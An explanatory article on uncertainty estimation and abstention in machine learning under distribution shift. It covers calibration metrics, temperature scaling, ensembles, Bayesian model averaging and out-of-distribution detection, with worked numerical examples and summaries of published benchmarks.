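# Can AI systems know when they are out of their depth? Uncertainty estimates and abstention under distribution shift

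## The idea of replacing robustness with self-knowledge

Engineers build a machine-learning system by fitting a model to a body of data, then check how often the model is right on further data from the same source. The resulting accuracy figure describes performance on similar cases but is a much weaker guide to performance on other cases, which systems in use receive all the time. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use, and robustness is the ability to stay accurate despite it.

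Most systems are robust only up to a point. One response is to make them more robust, with more varied data or better training methods. Another is to accept that they will sometimes fail but give them a way of detecting when failure is likely, so that they can decline to answer or hand the case to someone else. The second approach looks easier, and other branches of engineering have long relied on something similar. It is much less clear whether it can replace the first or only supplement it.

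### Shift and uncertainty

A driving system's camera software might learn to label objects from pictures taken by day. At night the pictures are darker and have less contrast, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian". Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the move from day to night as an example of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input does not. If x is the input and y is the correct answer, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. If the training pictures contained no bicycles, and the software therefore has no "bicycle" label, a bicycle is a semantic shift, an input for which the system has no correct answer available. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) contrasts this case with the night drive.

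Under semantic shift, abstaining loses no correct answers, because a model with a fixed list of labels will get the bicycle wrong whichever label it picks. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) hold in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the model should make no prediction in such cases, and they give the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. Under covariate shift, a right answer exists and a more robust model would find it. The software will also be right about many of the night-time pictures, so refusing to work at night would discard correct answers along with wrong ones. Robustness and abstention therefore compete mainly under covariate shift.

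A third possibility is that the relation between inputs and answers changes while the inputs look exactly as before, which Hodge and colleagues call concept shift. For example, a road authority might give an existing sign a new legal meaning, and inspecting a picture of the sign would not reveal the change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that familiar-looking inputs do not guarantee familiar conditions.

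A system needs a confidence score to notice its own failures. This is any number, given by the system or computed from it, that expresses how likely its answer is to be right. An image classifier usually gives each possible label a percentage, with the percentages adding up to 100%, and the highest one serves as the score. A system that can abstain answers if the score passes a threshold and declines otherwise. "Knowing" its limits is shorthand for the system having lower scores on the inputs it gets wrong.

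*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two sources of a low confidence score. Aleatoric uncertainty is ambiguity in the case itself. For example, a grey smear at the edge of the headlights might be a person or a post, and another million training pictures would not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data could remove it. For example, a picture might be sharp but show a type of vehicle that hardly appeared in training. The uncertainty caused by distribution shift is mostly epistemic.

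### The argument and its advocates

The strongest case for replacing robustness with self-knowledge is that a system need not be right everywhere if it reliably abstains where it would be wrong. A wrong answer does harm when someone acts on it, so if the system abstains, its ignorance leads to missed answers rather than accidents. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) gives a medical example, arguing that in triage, a model that reports having no reliable information about a drug interaction is safer than one that invents a dose and attaches 80% confidence to it.

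Abstaining also looks easier than answering accurately. Software that labels objects at night has to identify them from a bad picture, but to abstain it only has to detect that the picture is bad. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), an early and influential research agenda, makes a similar point about estimating a model's error rate on new, unlabelled data. Even when the new data look nothing like the training data and accurate prediction is hopeless, the estimate may still be feasible, since it only has to be a large number.

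The idea probably originated in the same agenda, in which Amodei and colleagues wanted a system that often performs well on new data and also "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can act conservatively or ask a human. The substitution argument relies on the second property to make up for the lack of the first. The agenda's examples show why the second property is attractive. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings transcribes noisy speech badly, often with high confidence. A medical classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with so much confidence that nobody flags the case for inspection. Had the confidence score been low, the error might have been harmless, especially in the medical example.

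Safety engineering has a similar idea. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) borrows its notion of "safe fail", the principle behind electrical fuses and the dead man's switches on trains. A fuse makes a fault less dangerous without preventing it. The machine-learning counterpart is the reject option, where the model signals that it cannot give a reliable prediction and a human operator typically takes over. But Varshney lists this alongside robust design as one of several strategies, so this too is not an argument for replacing robustness with self-knowledge.

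For autonomous machines, engineers write the demand for self-knowledge into the safety case, the documented argument that a machine is acceptably safe. As Hodge and colleagues explain, a safety case holds only for a stated set of operating conditions, called the operational design domain, so something has to detect when the machine leaves that domain. The European Union requires this by law for fully automated vehicles. The driving system must recognise the boundaries of its domain, including those set by rain, fog, time of day and light intensity, and be able to anticipate leaving it. On reaching a boundary, the system must perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre" that brings the vehicle to a standstill. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the maxim that systems should know what they do not know is also found in aviation and nuclear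 practice.

This rule provides less self-knowledge than the argument requires. The manufacturer sets the boundaries of the operating domain in advance, largely as conditions that a sensor or a map can check, so the rule is weakest against shifts that nobody thought to list. The model also may not be competent everywhere inside the domain. Hodge and colleagues describe a rare traffic sign that appears in only a handful of training pictures. The sign lies within the operating domain but outside what the model has learned, and a check on conditions such as rain would not detect the problem.

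The most ambitious version comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is concerned about powerful AI agents that pursue the wrong goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that takes no actions of its own and only estimates probabilities. It could serve as a guardrail that rejects an action when the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. This works only if the estimate isn't overconfident. Suppose two theories are equally plausible given the data, but one predicts that the action will certainly cause harm and the other that it certainly won't. Ordinary training may settle on the second theory and put the risk near zero. A Bayesian method averages the predictions of both theories, weighted by their plausibility, so it puts the risk at 50% and the guardrail rejects the action.

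An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), takes a more cautious approach than averaging the predictions of different theories. If one theory in a set is correct but nobody can tell which, using the highest estimate of harm from any of them guarantees that the danger is never understated. The paper's method does roughly this, but discounts theories that the data have made implausible. The resulting bounds on the true probability of harm hold only if the true theory was given some weight at the start.

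*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the newest statement of the idea, builds abstention into the output. When the predicted harm from releasing an answer exceeds the predicted harm from abstaining by more than a set margin, the system returns the symbol "noprediction", which can trigger a safe fallback. The paper's safety theorem is explicitly relative to what the data support, not to the truth, and it excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. This exclusion is reasonable for a theorem about hidden goals, but it leaves out most of the problem of distribution shift, because a shift produces honest mistakes from lack of data.

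### Four premises

The argument needs four things to be true.

- *Signal*: errors under shift show in the confidence score. If they do not, wrong answers come out looking like right ones and no threshold can separate them.
- *Transfer*: a threshold set on familiar data keeps its meaning on unfamiliar data. If it does not, the score may contain the right information while the cut-off lets the errors through, or silences the system altogether.
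- *Action*: the system acts on the score. If it does not, it registers the danger and answers anyway.
- *Fallback*: abstaining is safe and affordable. If it is not, silence is itself a failure, or costs so much that nobody can use the system.

A classifier in effect divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and tends to be least confident near the borders. Varshney notes that this is sensible where training examples are plentiful, because the border runs where examples of the two kinds overlap. Where there are no examples, the border's position depends entirely on assumptions built into the model, and distance from it is "fairly meaningless". An input unlike anything in training can therefore fall far from every border and get a high confidence score. Such scores pick up aleatoric uncertainty but can miss epistemic uncertainty, the kind that matters here. Varshney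 advises ignoring the score for rare combinations of features and always sending those cases to a person. That requires a separate test of whether an input is rare, known as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and even a perfect test of the inputs would not detect concept shift.

Acting on an uncertainty estimate is nearly trivial for a classifier with a threshold in its code. Bengio and colleagues (2026) deliberately keep it simple by putting the decision to withhold an answer in separate code outside the predictor. It is no longer trivial when the same model must produce both the answers and the refusals.

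Amodei and colleagues recognized that a system may not be able to fall back on asking a human when time is short. The European rules instead require the car to stop in the safest possible place given the surrounding traffic, with braking that should normally stay within 4 metres per second squared. But finding and reaching that place is a driving task, and the car has to do it at the edge of the conditions for which it was designed. So the fallback still needs a small part of the robustness that the argument hoped to do without.

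### Why calibration is not enough

A system's confidence can be "good" in two senses. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the success rate, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values. A system can have one without the other, as a small invented example shows.

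Two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A assigns 80% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 99% to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence when right | 80% | 99% |
| Confidence when wrong | 80% | 95% |
| Average gap between confidence and success rate | 0 points | 19.8 points |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Answers given at a 97% threshold | none | 80, all right |

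Model A is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to abstain. It answers every question, errors included, if the threshold is 80% or lower, and none if the threshold is higher. Ovadia and colleagues note more generally that a model returning the base rate for every case is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Model B is badly calibrated, because the answers it gives with 95% confidence are never right. Yet a threshold of 97% removes all 20 errors and keeps all 80 correct answers.

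The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here the positives are the right answers. Model B scores the right answer higher in all 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so its AUROC is 1. Model A ties every pair, and a tie conventionally counts as half, so its AUROC is 0.5. Researchers also use AUROC for a different task, separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. An AUROC figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what the positives and negatives were.

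A single summary number can hide all this. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Model A scores 0.160 and Model B scores 0.181, so Model A rates better even though it can never usefully abstain.

Calibration is still useful. A user can estimate from Model A's scores how many of the next 100 answers will be wrong. An absolute threshold, such as a guardrail's limit on the probability of harm, can also be interpreted in advance only if the probabilities are calibrated. A user who took Model B's scores at face value and set the threshold at 90% would receive all 20 errors. To find out that the threshold should be between 95% and 99%, the user needs a batch of answers already marked right or wrong.

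A shift can make the chosen threshold fail. Suppose Model B gave its 100 answers by day, and at night it gets only 60 of 100 right, assigning 99.8% confidence to the right answers and 99.3% to the wrong ones. The ranking is still perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but every answer now clears the 97% threshold, so 40 errors go through. If the scores had all dropped below 97% instead, the system would have abstained on every question, which is safer but no more useful. A threshold of 99.5% would separate the right answers from the wrong ones, but finding it would require labelled answers from the night. Amodei and colleagues assume that few or no such labels will be available in deployment, and Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration on familiar data does not guarantee calibration on shifted data, so the daytime threshold cannot simply be trusted.

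Even with labels from both conditions, one threshold would not be enough. If day and night cases arrive mixed, any threshold high enough to reject the nighttime errors made with 99.3% confidence also rejects every correct daytime answer given with 99% confidence. In this example, a model that ranks answers perfectly within each condition has an AUROC of 0.62 over the combined 200 answers.

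## Calibration and what happens to it when the data change

In the invented example of day and night pictures, a threshold that removed every error by day let 40 errors through at night. Since 2019, researchers have repeatedly measured how far the scores of real systems drift. They have mostly used image classifiers, because they can easily damage a picture by a controlled amount without changing its correct label. Their studies report calibration far more often than discrimination, so they mainly test the transfer premise, which is that a confidence of 90% means the same thing on unfamiliar data as on familiar data.

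### Measuring calibration

A single answer is either right or wrong, so it cannot show whether 80% was the right confidence for it. Researchers therefore group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

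Here n is the total number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share that were right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, which fall into three bins.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 50 | 95% | 84% | 11 points | 0.055 |
| 70–80% | 30 | 75% | 70% | 5 points | 0.015 |
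| 50–60% | 20 | 55% | 60% | 5 points | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.08, so the model's confidence is off by 8 percentage points on average. The model is overconfident in the first two bins and underconfident in the last. Because the formula uses absolute gaps, the underconfidence adds to the error instead of cancelling the overconfidence.

But errors can cancel inside a bin. Model B from the previous section, with its two confidence levels of 99% and 95%, had an average gap of 0.198. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used 15 bins of equal width, which would put all of Model B's answers in the same bin and lower its ECE to 0.182. Using more bins can reduce this cancellation, but a bin with few answers will show a gap by chance. In a comparison of models from one family in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues,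 2021), the number of bins determined whether the more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated.

The Brier score needs no bins, and it splits into parts that separate calibration from usefulness:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty depends only on the model's overall success rate. If that rate is 80%, uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Resolution is the average squared difference between the success rate at each confidence level and the overall success rate, so it is high when success rates vary widely across confidence levels. Reliability is the average squared difference between each confidence level and the success rate at that level, so a lower value is better, despite the name.

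Model A has a resolution of 0 and a reliability of 0, so its whole score of 0.16 is uncertainty. Model B's two confidence levels have success rates of 100% and 0%, so its resolution is 0.16, the highest possible here, which cancels the uncertainty. Its score of 0.181 is therefore all reliability, almost all of it from the wrong answers given with 95% confidence.

### Three ways to get better confidence scores

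Guo and colleagues found that neural networks had become overconfident as they became more accurate. A 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a standard dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, while a much older five-layer design had 4.9%. They attribute this to the training objective, which scores a network on the probability it assigns to the correct label. Once a large network labels nearly every training picture correctly, it can improve its score only by raising its confidence. In one training run, the error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

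Their remedy, temperature scaling, is very simple. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each label. To turn the logits into probabilities, it exponentiates each one and divides by the total. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single number T, the temperature, before this step:

probability of label k = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With logits of 4, 2 and 0, the ordinary probabilities (T = 1) are about 87%, 12% and 2%. At T = 2 they are about 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, but the top label stays the same, so accuracy does not change. After training, engineers choose the T that gives the correct labels the highest likelihood on labelled examples the network has not seen. For the 110-layer network this cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Because the method applies one rule to every answer, it does little to improve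 the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. It also assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the examples used to fit T come from the same distribution as those the system will later receive.

The other two methods change the prediction itself. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. In dropout sampling, the network also does this when it makes predictions. It processes the same picture many times, with different units off each time, and averages the probabilities. If the runs produce different answers, the average is less confident than the individual runs.

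A deep ensemble applies the same idea to separate networks. Engineers train ten networks, for example, on the same data from different random starting points and average their probabilities. Training makes the networks agree on familiar pictures but not necessarily on others, so disagreement is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty. If five networks are 95% confident that a shape is a pedestrian and five are 95% confident that it is a post, the ensemble's confidence is 50%. Ten networks take ten times the storage and computing power of one, while dropout sampling stores only one network but runs it repeatedly.

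### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of these methods, and of several approximations to Bayesian inference, under distribution shift. They trained on clean pictures from CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They then tested on 80 damaged versions of each test set, made with 16 kinds of corruption (such as blur and noise) at five levels of intensity. They also used data from the advertising company Criteo to predict whether someone will click on an advertisement. They simulated shift in these data by replacing the values of categorical features at random, roughly as happens when old categories disappear and new ones arrive.

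The paper's appendix gives the spread of ECE across the shifted versions. Each cell below shows the median, then the 75th percentile.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
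| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling removed more than half of the plain network's median calibration error but only about a third of it at the 75th percentile. As expected of a correction fitted to clean images, it removes the overconfidence present on those images but cannot adjust when accuracy falls further than confidence does. Ensembles performed best on both sets of images. Their advantage did not come from size alone, since single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong shift. Five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Applying dropout sampling only to the network's last layer takes less computation, but its 75th-percentile ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.292, no improvement on the plain network.

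On Criteo, temperature scaling made calibration worse at both the median and the 75th percentile. The ensemble's ECE was also slightly higher than the plain network's, even though its Brier score was better (a median of 0.366 against 0.385). The common summary of this benchmark, that ensembles win, therefore holds for images and for overall prediction quality, but not for calibration on every dataset. On MNIST, a small set of handwritten digits, a Bayesian approximation called stochastic variational inference did best under shift, but it did very badly on Criteo, with a median ECE of 0.254.

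Ovadia and colleagues trained a network to sort messages from ten newsgroups and then gave it messages from ten others. Only the ensemble's predictions were consistently more uncertain on the new topics, and temperature scaling barely raised uncertainty.

In a genomics task, networks learned to assign DNA sequences to ten classes of bacteria with about 80% accuracy, and were then tested on a mixture of sequences from those ten classes and 60 others. Among answers given with at least 90% confidence, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time. Someone who accepted only those answers, expecting at most one error in ten, would have received more than one in three. This is a harsher test than damaged pictures because the 60 new classes are a semantic shift, and much of the failure is a failure to detect OOD inputs.

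The finding about temperature scaling has held up on newer systems. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pretrained models for satellite images, fitting the temperature on clean images and then adding cloud. Under heavy cloud, one model's ECE was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped somewhat. Replacing the final part of the classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model with its own estimate of uncertainty, roughly halved the overconfidence with little change in accuracy.

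### Better models, or two errors that cancel

Two years after the benchmark, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models from 16 families and found that some of the newest were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones. Calibration still got worse as the researchers corrupted the pictures more heavily, but it did so more slowly in the newer families, especially vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean pictures, but in most families they were better calibrated under strong corruption.

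This is good news for calibration, but it weakens the case for relying on self-knowledge instead of robustness. In the same study, accuracy and calibration under shift were strongly correlated, so the models with the most trustworthy confidence on damaged pictures were largely the robust ones, which made fewer errors for a confidence score to catch.

Minderer and colleagues also asked whether accuracy or calibration matters more to a user who can abstain. They compared a model whose error rate was 3 points lower with one whose ECE was 0.03 lower, and calculated the total penalty for errors and abstentions. The more accurate model had the lower penalty in most practical settings. However, the test slightly favors accuracy because it fixes the share of cases that the model declines, so only the ranking of the answers by confidence matters. Calibrated numbers are more useful to a hospital that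 sets a confidence threshold in advance, without knowing what share of cases will fall below it.

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer image models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, became better calibrated under shift. Their expected calibration error was 0.022 to 0.037 lower on ImageNet-V2, a fresh set of pictures collected by the original ImageNet procedure, than on the original test pictures. For three older designs, it was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

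This is because the newer models were underconfident before the shift. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of clean ImageNet images correctly, with an ECE of 0.094. If it was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%. Shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, so it narrowed the gap between the two.

A falling ECE is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge. Suppose a model assigns 77% confidence to every answer and gets 86% right on clean pictures, giving an ECE of 0.09. If corruption lowers its accuracy to 77%, its ECE falls to zero, although its confidence has not changed. If accuracy falls to 60%, the ECE rises to 0.17. At moderate levels of shift, this model would show the same improvement as the real ones while having no information about its own errors.

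A better test is to remove the initial bias before measuring the effect of corruption. Minderer and colleagues had already done this for EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, an earlier family with the same pattern. These models were underconfident on clean pictures, and their calibration seemed to improve with corruption. After temperature scaling on clean pictures, calibration error rose with corruption for every model in the comparison, including these. The likely source of the bias was label smoothing, a training technique that replaces a target of 100% for the correct label with something slightly lower. When the researchers trained networks with different amounts of smoothing, the best amount depended on the level of corruption. After temperature scaling, training without smoothing was best at every level. Smoothing had only lowered confidence, which helps when the reduction happens to match the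 model's overconfidence.

Hekler and colleagues' recalibration results agree with this. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016 by raising its confidence, which removed the underconfidence that had protected it under shift. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural images chosen because an older network misclassified them, the recalibrated ConvNeXt was worse calibrated than the original. For EVA, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five corruption levels and by 0.034 at the fifth, and the more elaborate recalibration methods also worsened calibration at those levels. The same mechanism could explain the Criteo result, if the plain network there was slightly underconfident on familiar data.

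The newer models' confidence does seem to track their accuracy better than the older models' did, though the improvement is much smaller than the raw figures suggest. The gap between confidence and accuracy changed less in the newer models, and their ECE under severe shift was lower even after recalibration. Underconfidence can also be a sensible choice where errors have serious consequences, as Hekler and colleagues note for medicine. But someone has to choose how underconfident the system should be before knowing the shift, and on familiar data the system will decline cases it would have got right.

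It is also unclear how far the pattern extends. When Hekler and colleagues retrained the models on photographs of skin lesions and corrupted the test pictures, calibration error rose along with classification error in all of them, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They suspect that the good calibration on ImageNet came from pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures. If so, good calibration may be hardest to achieve in specialised fields, where such collections do not exist.

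### Calibrating with shift in mind

Temperature scaling may fail only because engineers fit it to clean data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested methods designed for shift in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* Their eight tasks involved shifts that occur in practice, including mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different stains and wildlife photographs from new places. They trained 420 models and combined five training methods with ten ways of recalibrating afterwards.

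For single models, the most effective technique was to add pictures unrelated to the task to the recalibration set. These were photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary calibration examples, and the same photographs helped with both recognising animals and reading chest X-rays. A recent method designed for distribution shift also used such pictures. Once the older methods used them too, it had no significant advantage, and plain temperature scaling did at least as well.

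On several datasets, the methods that were best calibrated under shift were noticeably worse calibrated on familiar data. Training with label smoothing and a penalty on confident predictions halved the ECE under shift on two datasets compared with ordinary training, before any recalibration, but it also often worsened calibration on familiar data. This looks a lot like the bias that Minderer and colleagues identified. Texture photographs contain no information about what a new scanner does to a mammogram, so it is hard to see how a calibrator could learn much from them beyond lowering confidence in general. None of these methods comes with a guarantee for an unknown kind of shift.

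Ensembles again did well, and there is reason to think their caution is more useful. The confidence of an averaged prediction cannot exceed the average confidence of the networks in the ensemble, and it is lower whenever they disagree about the top label. If each network is calibrated and the ensemble is more accurate than its members, the ensemble must be somewhat underconfident on familiar data. Unlike the bias from label smoothing, this bias varies from one picture to the next and grows where the networks disagree. In Roschewitz and colleagues' experiments, applying temperature scaling to the individual networks before averaging gave better calibration under shift. Applying it to the ensemble afterwards, which removes the underconfidence, often gave better calibration on familiar data. Adding texture photographs often made ensembles worse, perhaps because averaging had already made them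 cautious enough.

Ensembles of models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones gave the best results overall. They were also more accurate, so here too better confidence scores came with greater robustness.

### Why exact Bayesian averaging can do worse

Researchers often describe an ensemble as an approximation to full Bayesian averaging that takes less computation. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 also relies on Bayesian averaging, but over theories instead of whole networks. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reported that a closer approximation can be less reliable under shift. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples the plausible networks much more faithfully than ensembles do but is too slow for most practical purposes. The resulting averages were accurate on familiar data but surprisingly fragile under covariate shift.

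Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explained why Bayesian model averaging can do worse than a single ordinary network when the data change. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the Bayesian average was about 5 percentage points more accurate than the single network. On heavily pixelated pictures that a person could still recognise, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the single network.

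The simplest case of their explanation involves handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are black in every training picture. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weights that the network multiplies it by don't affect any training prediction, and the data provide no information about them. The weights' posterior distribution is therefore the same as their prior, the distribution assumed before training, and each sampled network has random values for them. If noise brightens the corner pixels at test time, the network multiplies the noise by those random weights and passes the result to the next layer.

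Ordinary training avoids this because its penalty on large weights pushes towards zero any weight that does not improve the fit, so the network ignores the corner pixels however bright they become. Deep ensembles, which average networks trained this way, and dropout sampling, which also starts from ordinary training, avoid the problem for the same reason. Izmailov and colleagues proved more generally that whenever the training inputs satisfy a fixed linear relation, such as two pixels always having the same brightness, a Bayesian average over networks of this kind is sensitive to inputs that break it. Noise breaks many such relations, and it was among the most damaging corruptions in their tests.

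Izmailov and colleagues argue that low confidence would not excuse the Bayesian average's low accuracy, because a good representation of uncertainty should not mean having little idea about a picture that is still clearly recognisable. Their measurements also give little evidence that its confidence was suitably low. The Bayesian averages had a lower ECE than a single network on average, but under heavy corruption they were much worse than ensembles, and for pixelation and one kind of noise they were worse than the single network as well.

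A prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training data do not vary partly fixes the problem. With this prior, the Bayesian average matched ensembles on ECE, although it still did worse than a single network on images with altered contrast. The prior encodes an assumption about what the model should ignore when the training data provide no evidence. Under shift, both the accuracy of a Bayesian average and the meaning of its confidence depend on such assumptions, and the training data cannot show whether they are right.

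## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

In the bacteria test described above, many of the most confident answers were wrong because the sequences came from classes the networks had no label for. A system might avoid such errors by checking whether each input comes from a different distribution than the training data before relying on the classifier's confidence. This is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and it aims to identify such inputs whether or not the model's answer is right.

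### The task and its measures

An OOD detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, describe the inputs that a system receives in use as a mixture:

D = (1 − π) D_in + π D_out

Here D_in is the distribution of the training data, D_out is a distribution of unfamiliar inputs, and π is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. Engineers who build an OOD detector usually have examples only from D_in and know neither D_out nor π, whereas those who build a classifier for cats and dogs have examples of both animals.

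The most common measure of a detector is AUROC, here the chance that it scores a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one. The other usual measure, FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Engineers can set this threshold using only familiar data, so they know in advance that the detector will reject about 5% of familiar inputs, but not how many unfamiliar ones it will accept.

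A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar inputs. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, and the threshold is set to wrongly flag 5% of familiar inputs, the detector misses 43% of unfamiliar inputs at an AUROC of 0.90, 25% at 0.95, and 5% at 0.99.

### Scores taken from a classifier

The simplest detector reuses the classifier's own confidence, the maximum softmax probability:

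s(x) = maxₖ p(y = k | x)

A low value counts as a sign of novelty. The energy score uses the logits instead:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Higher energy suggests that an input is unlike the training data. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 14, 12 and 10, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Their energies differ, at −4.1 and −14.1, because energy also depends on how large the logits are overall.

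Other detectors use the features, the list of numbers φ(x) that the network computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these features lie from the nearest class average μₖ:

d(x) = minₖ (φ(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μₖ)

The matrix Σ describes how much the features of familiar inputs vary around their class averages. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, unrelated to it, has a standard deviation of 10. A deviation of 5 adds 25 to the distance in the first feature but only 0.25 in the second, where deviations of that size are common among familiar inputs.

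The trouble with output scores is partly mathematical. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Anyone who starts from an input x and multiplies it by an ever larger number α eventually stays inside one region, where

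zₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

for fixed vₖ and aₖ. The gap between the top two logits then grows in proportion to α, and the confidence tends to 100%. This holds for almost every direction, under a mild condition that ordinary training is very unlikely to violate. Temperature scaling does not help, because dividing the logits by 2 only makes the network reach the same confidence further out. A reject option based on confidence fails for the same reason.

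The theorem makes precise Varshney's warning that distance from a class border means little where there are no data. It does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed maximum, or hold for all classifiers. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, which compute their logits from distances to the training examples, give every label roughly equal probability far from the data.

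Values in medical records have no fixed maximum, and the problem appears there in practice. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. They then multiplied one feature of the records by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 and checked whether the models' uncertainty separated the altered records from the originals. For most methods, including ordinary ensembles, AUROC fell below 0.5 as the multiplier grew, meaning the models tended to be more certain about the altered records than the real ones. The neural classifiers that avoided this pattern were also the two worst at predicting deaths.

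In a more realistic test, Ulmer and colleagues also left groups such as epilepsy patients or planned admissions out of the training data, then reintroduced them to see whether each method could pick them out. Nearly every method failed, except when the group was newborns, who differed from the other patients in more features than any other group did.

### Modelling the inputs or the uncertainty

A more direct approach is to train a generative model, which estimates the probability density p(x) of the inputs themselves, and flag any input with a low density. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested a generative model trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles by giving it photographs of house numbers from a dataset called SVHN. The model assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 photographs.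 The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the CIFAR-10 photographs 3.464, where fewer bits mean a more likely picture. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference was about 3,300 bits per picture.

Three types of generative model assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs they were trained on. Models trained on pictures of clothing did the same with handwritten digits. The effect runs in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

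The result is less surprising given that samples may almost never fall near a distribution's densest point. If 3,072 numbers each follow a standard normal distribution, the most likely list is all zeros. Yet random lists almost always lie about 55 units from that point, because far more of the possible lists are further out. Similarly, an image with little variation can have a high density without resembling anything in the training data.

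Bayesian methods and ensembles take another route and measure epistemic uncertainty. If Θ stands for the network's parameters, which the data leave partly undetermined, the total uncertainty splits in two:

H(E[p(y | x, Θ)]) = E[H(p(y | x, Θ))] + I(Y; Θ)

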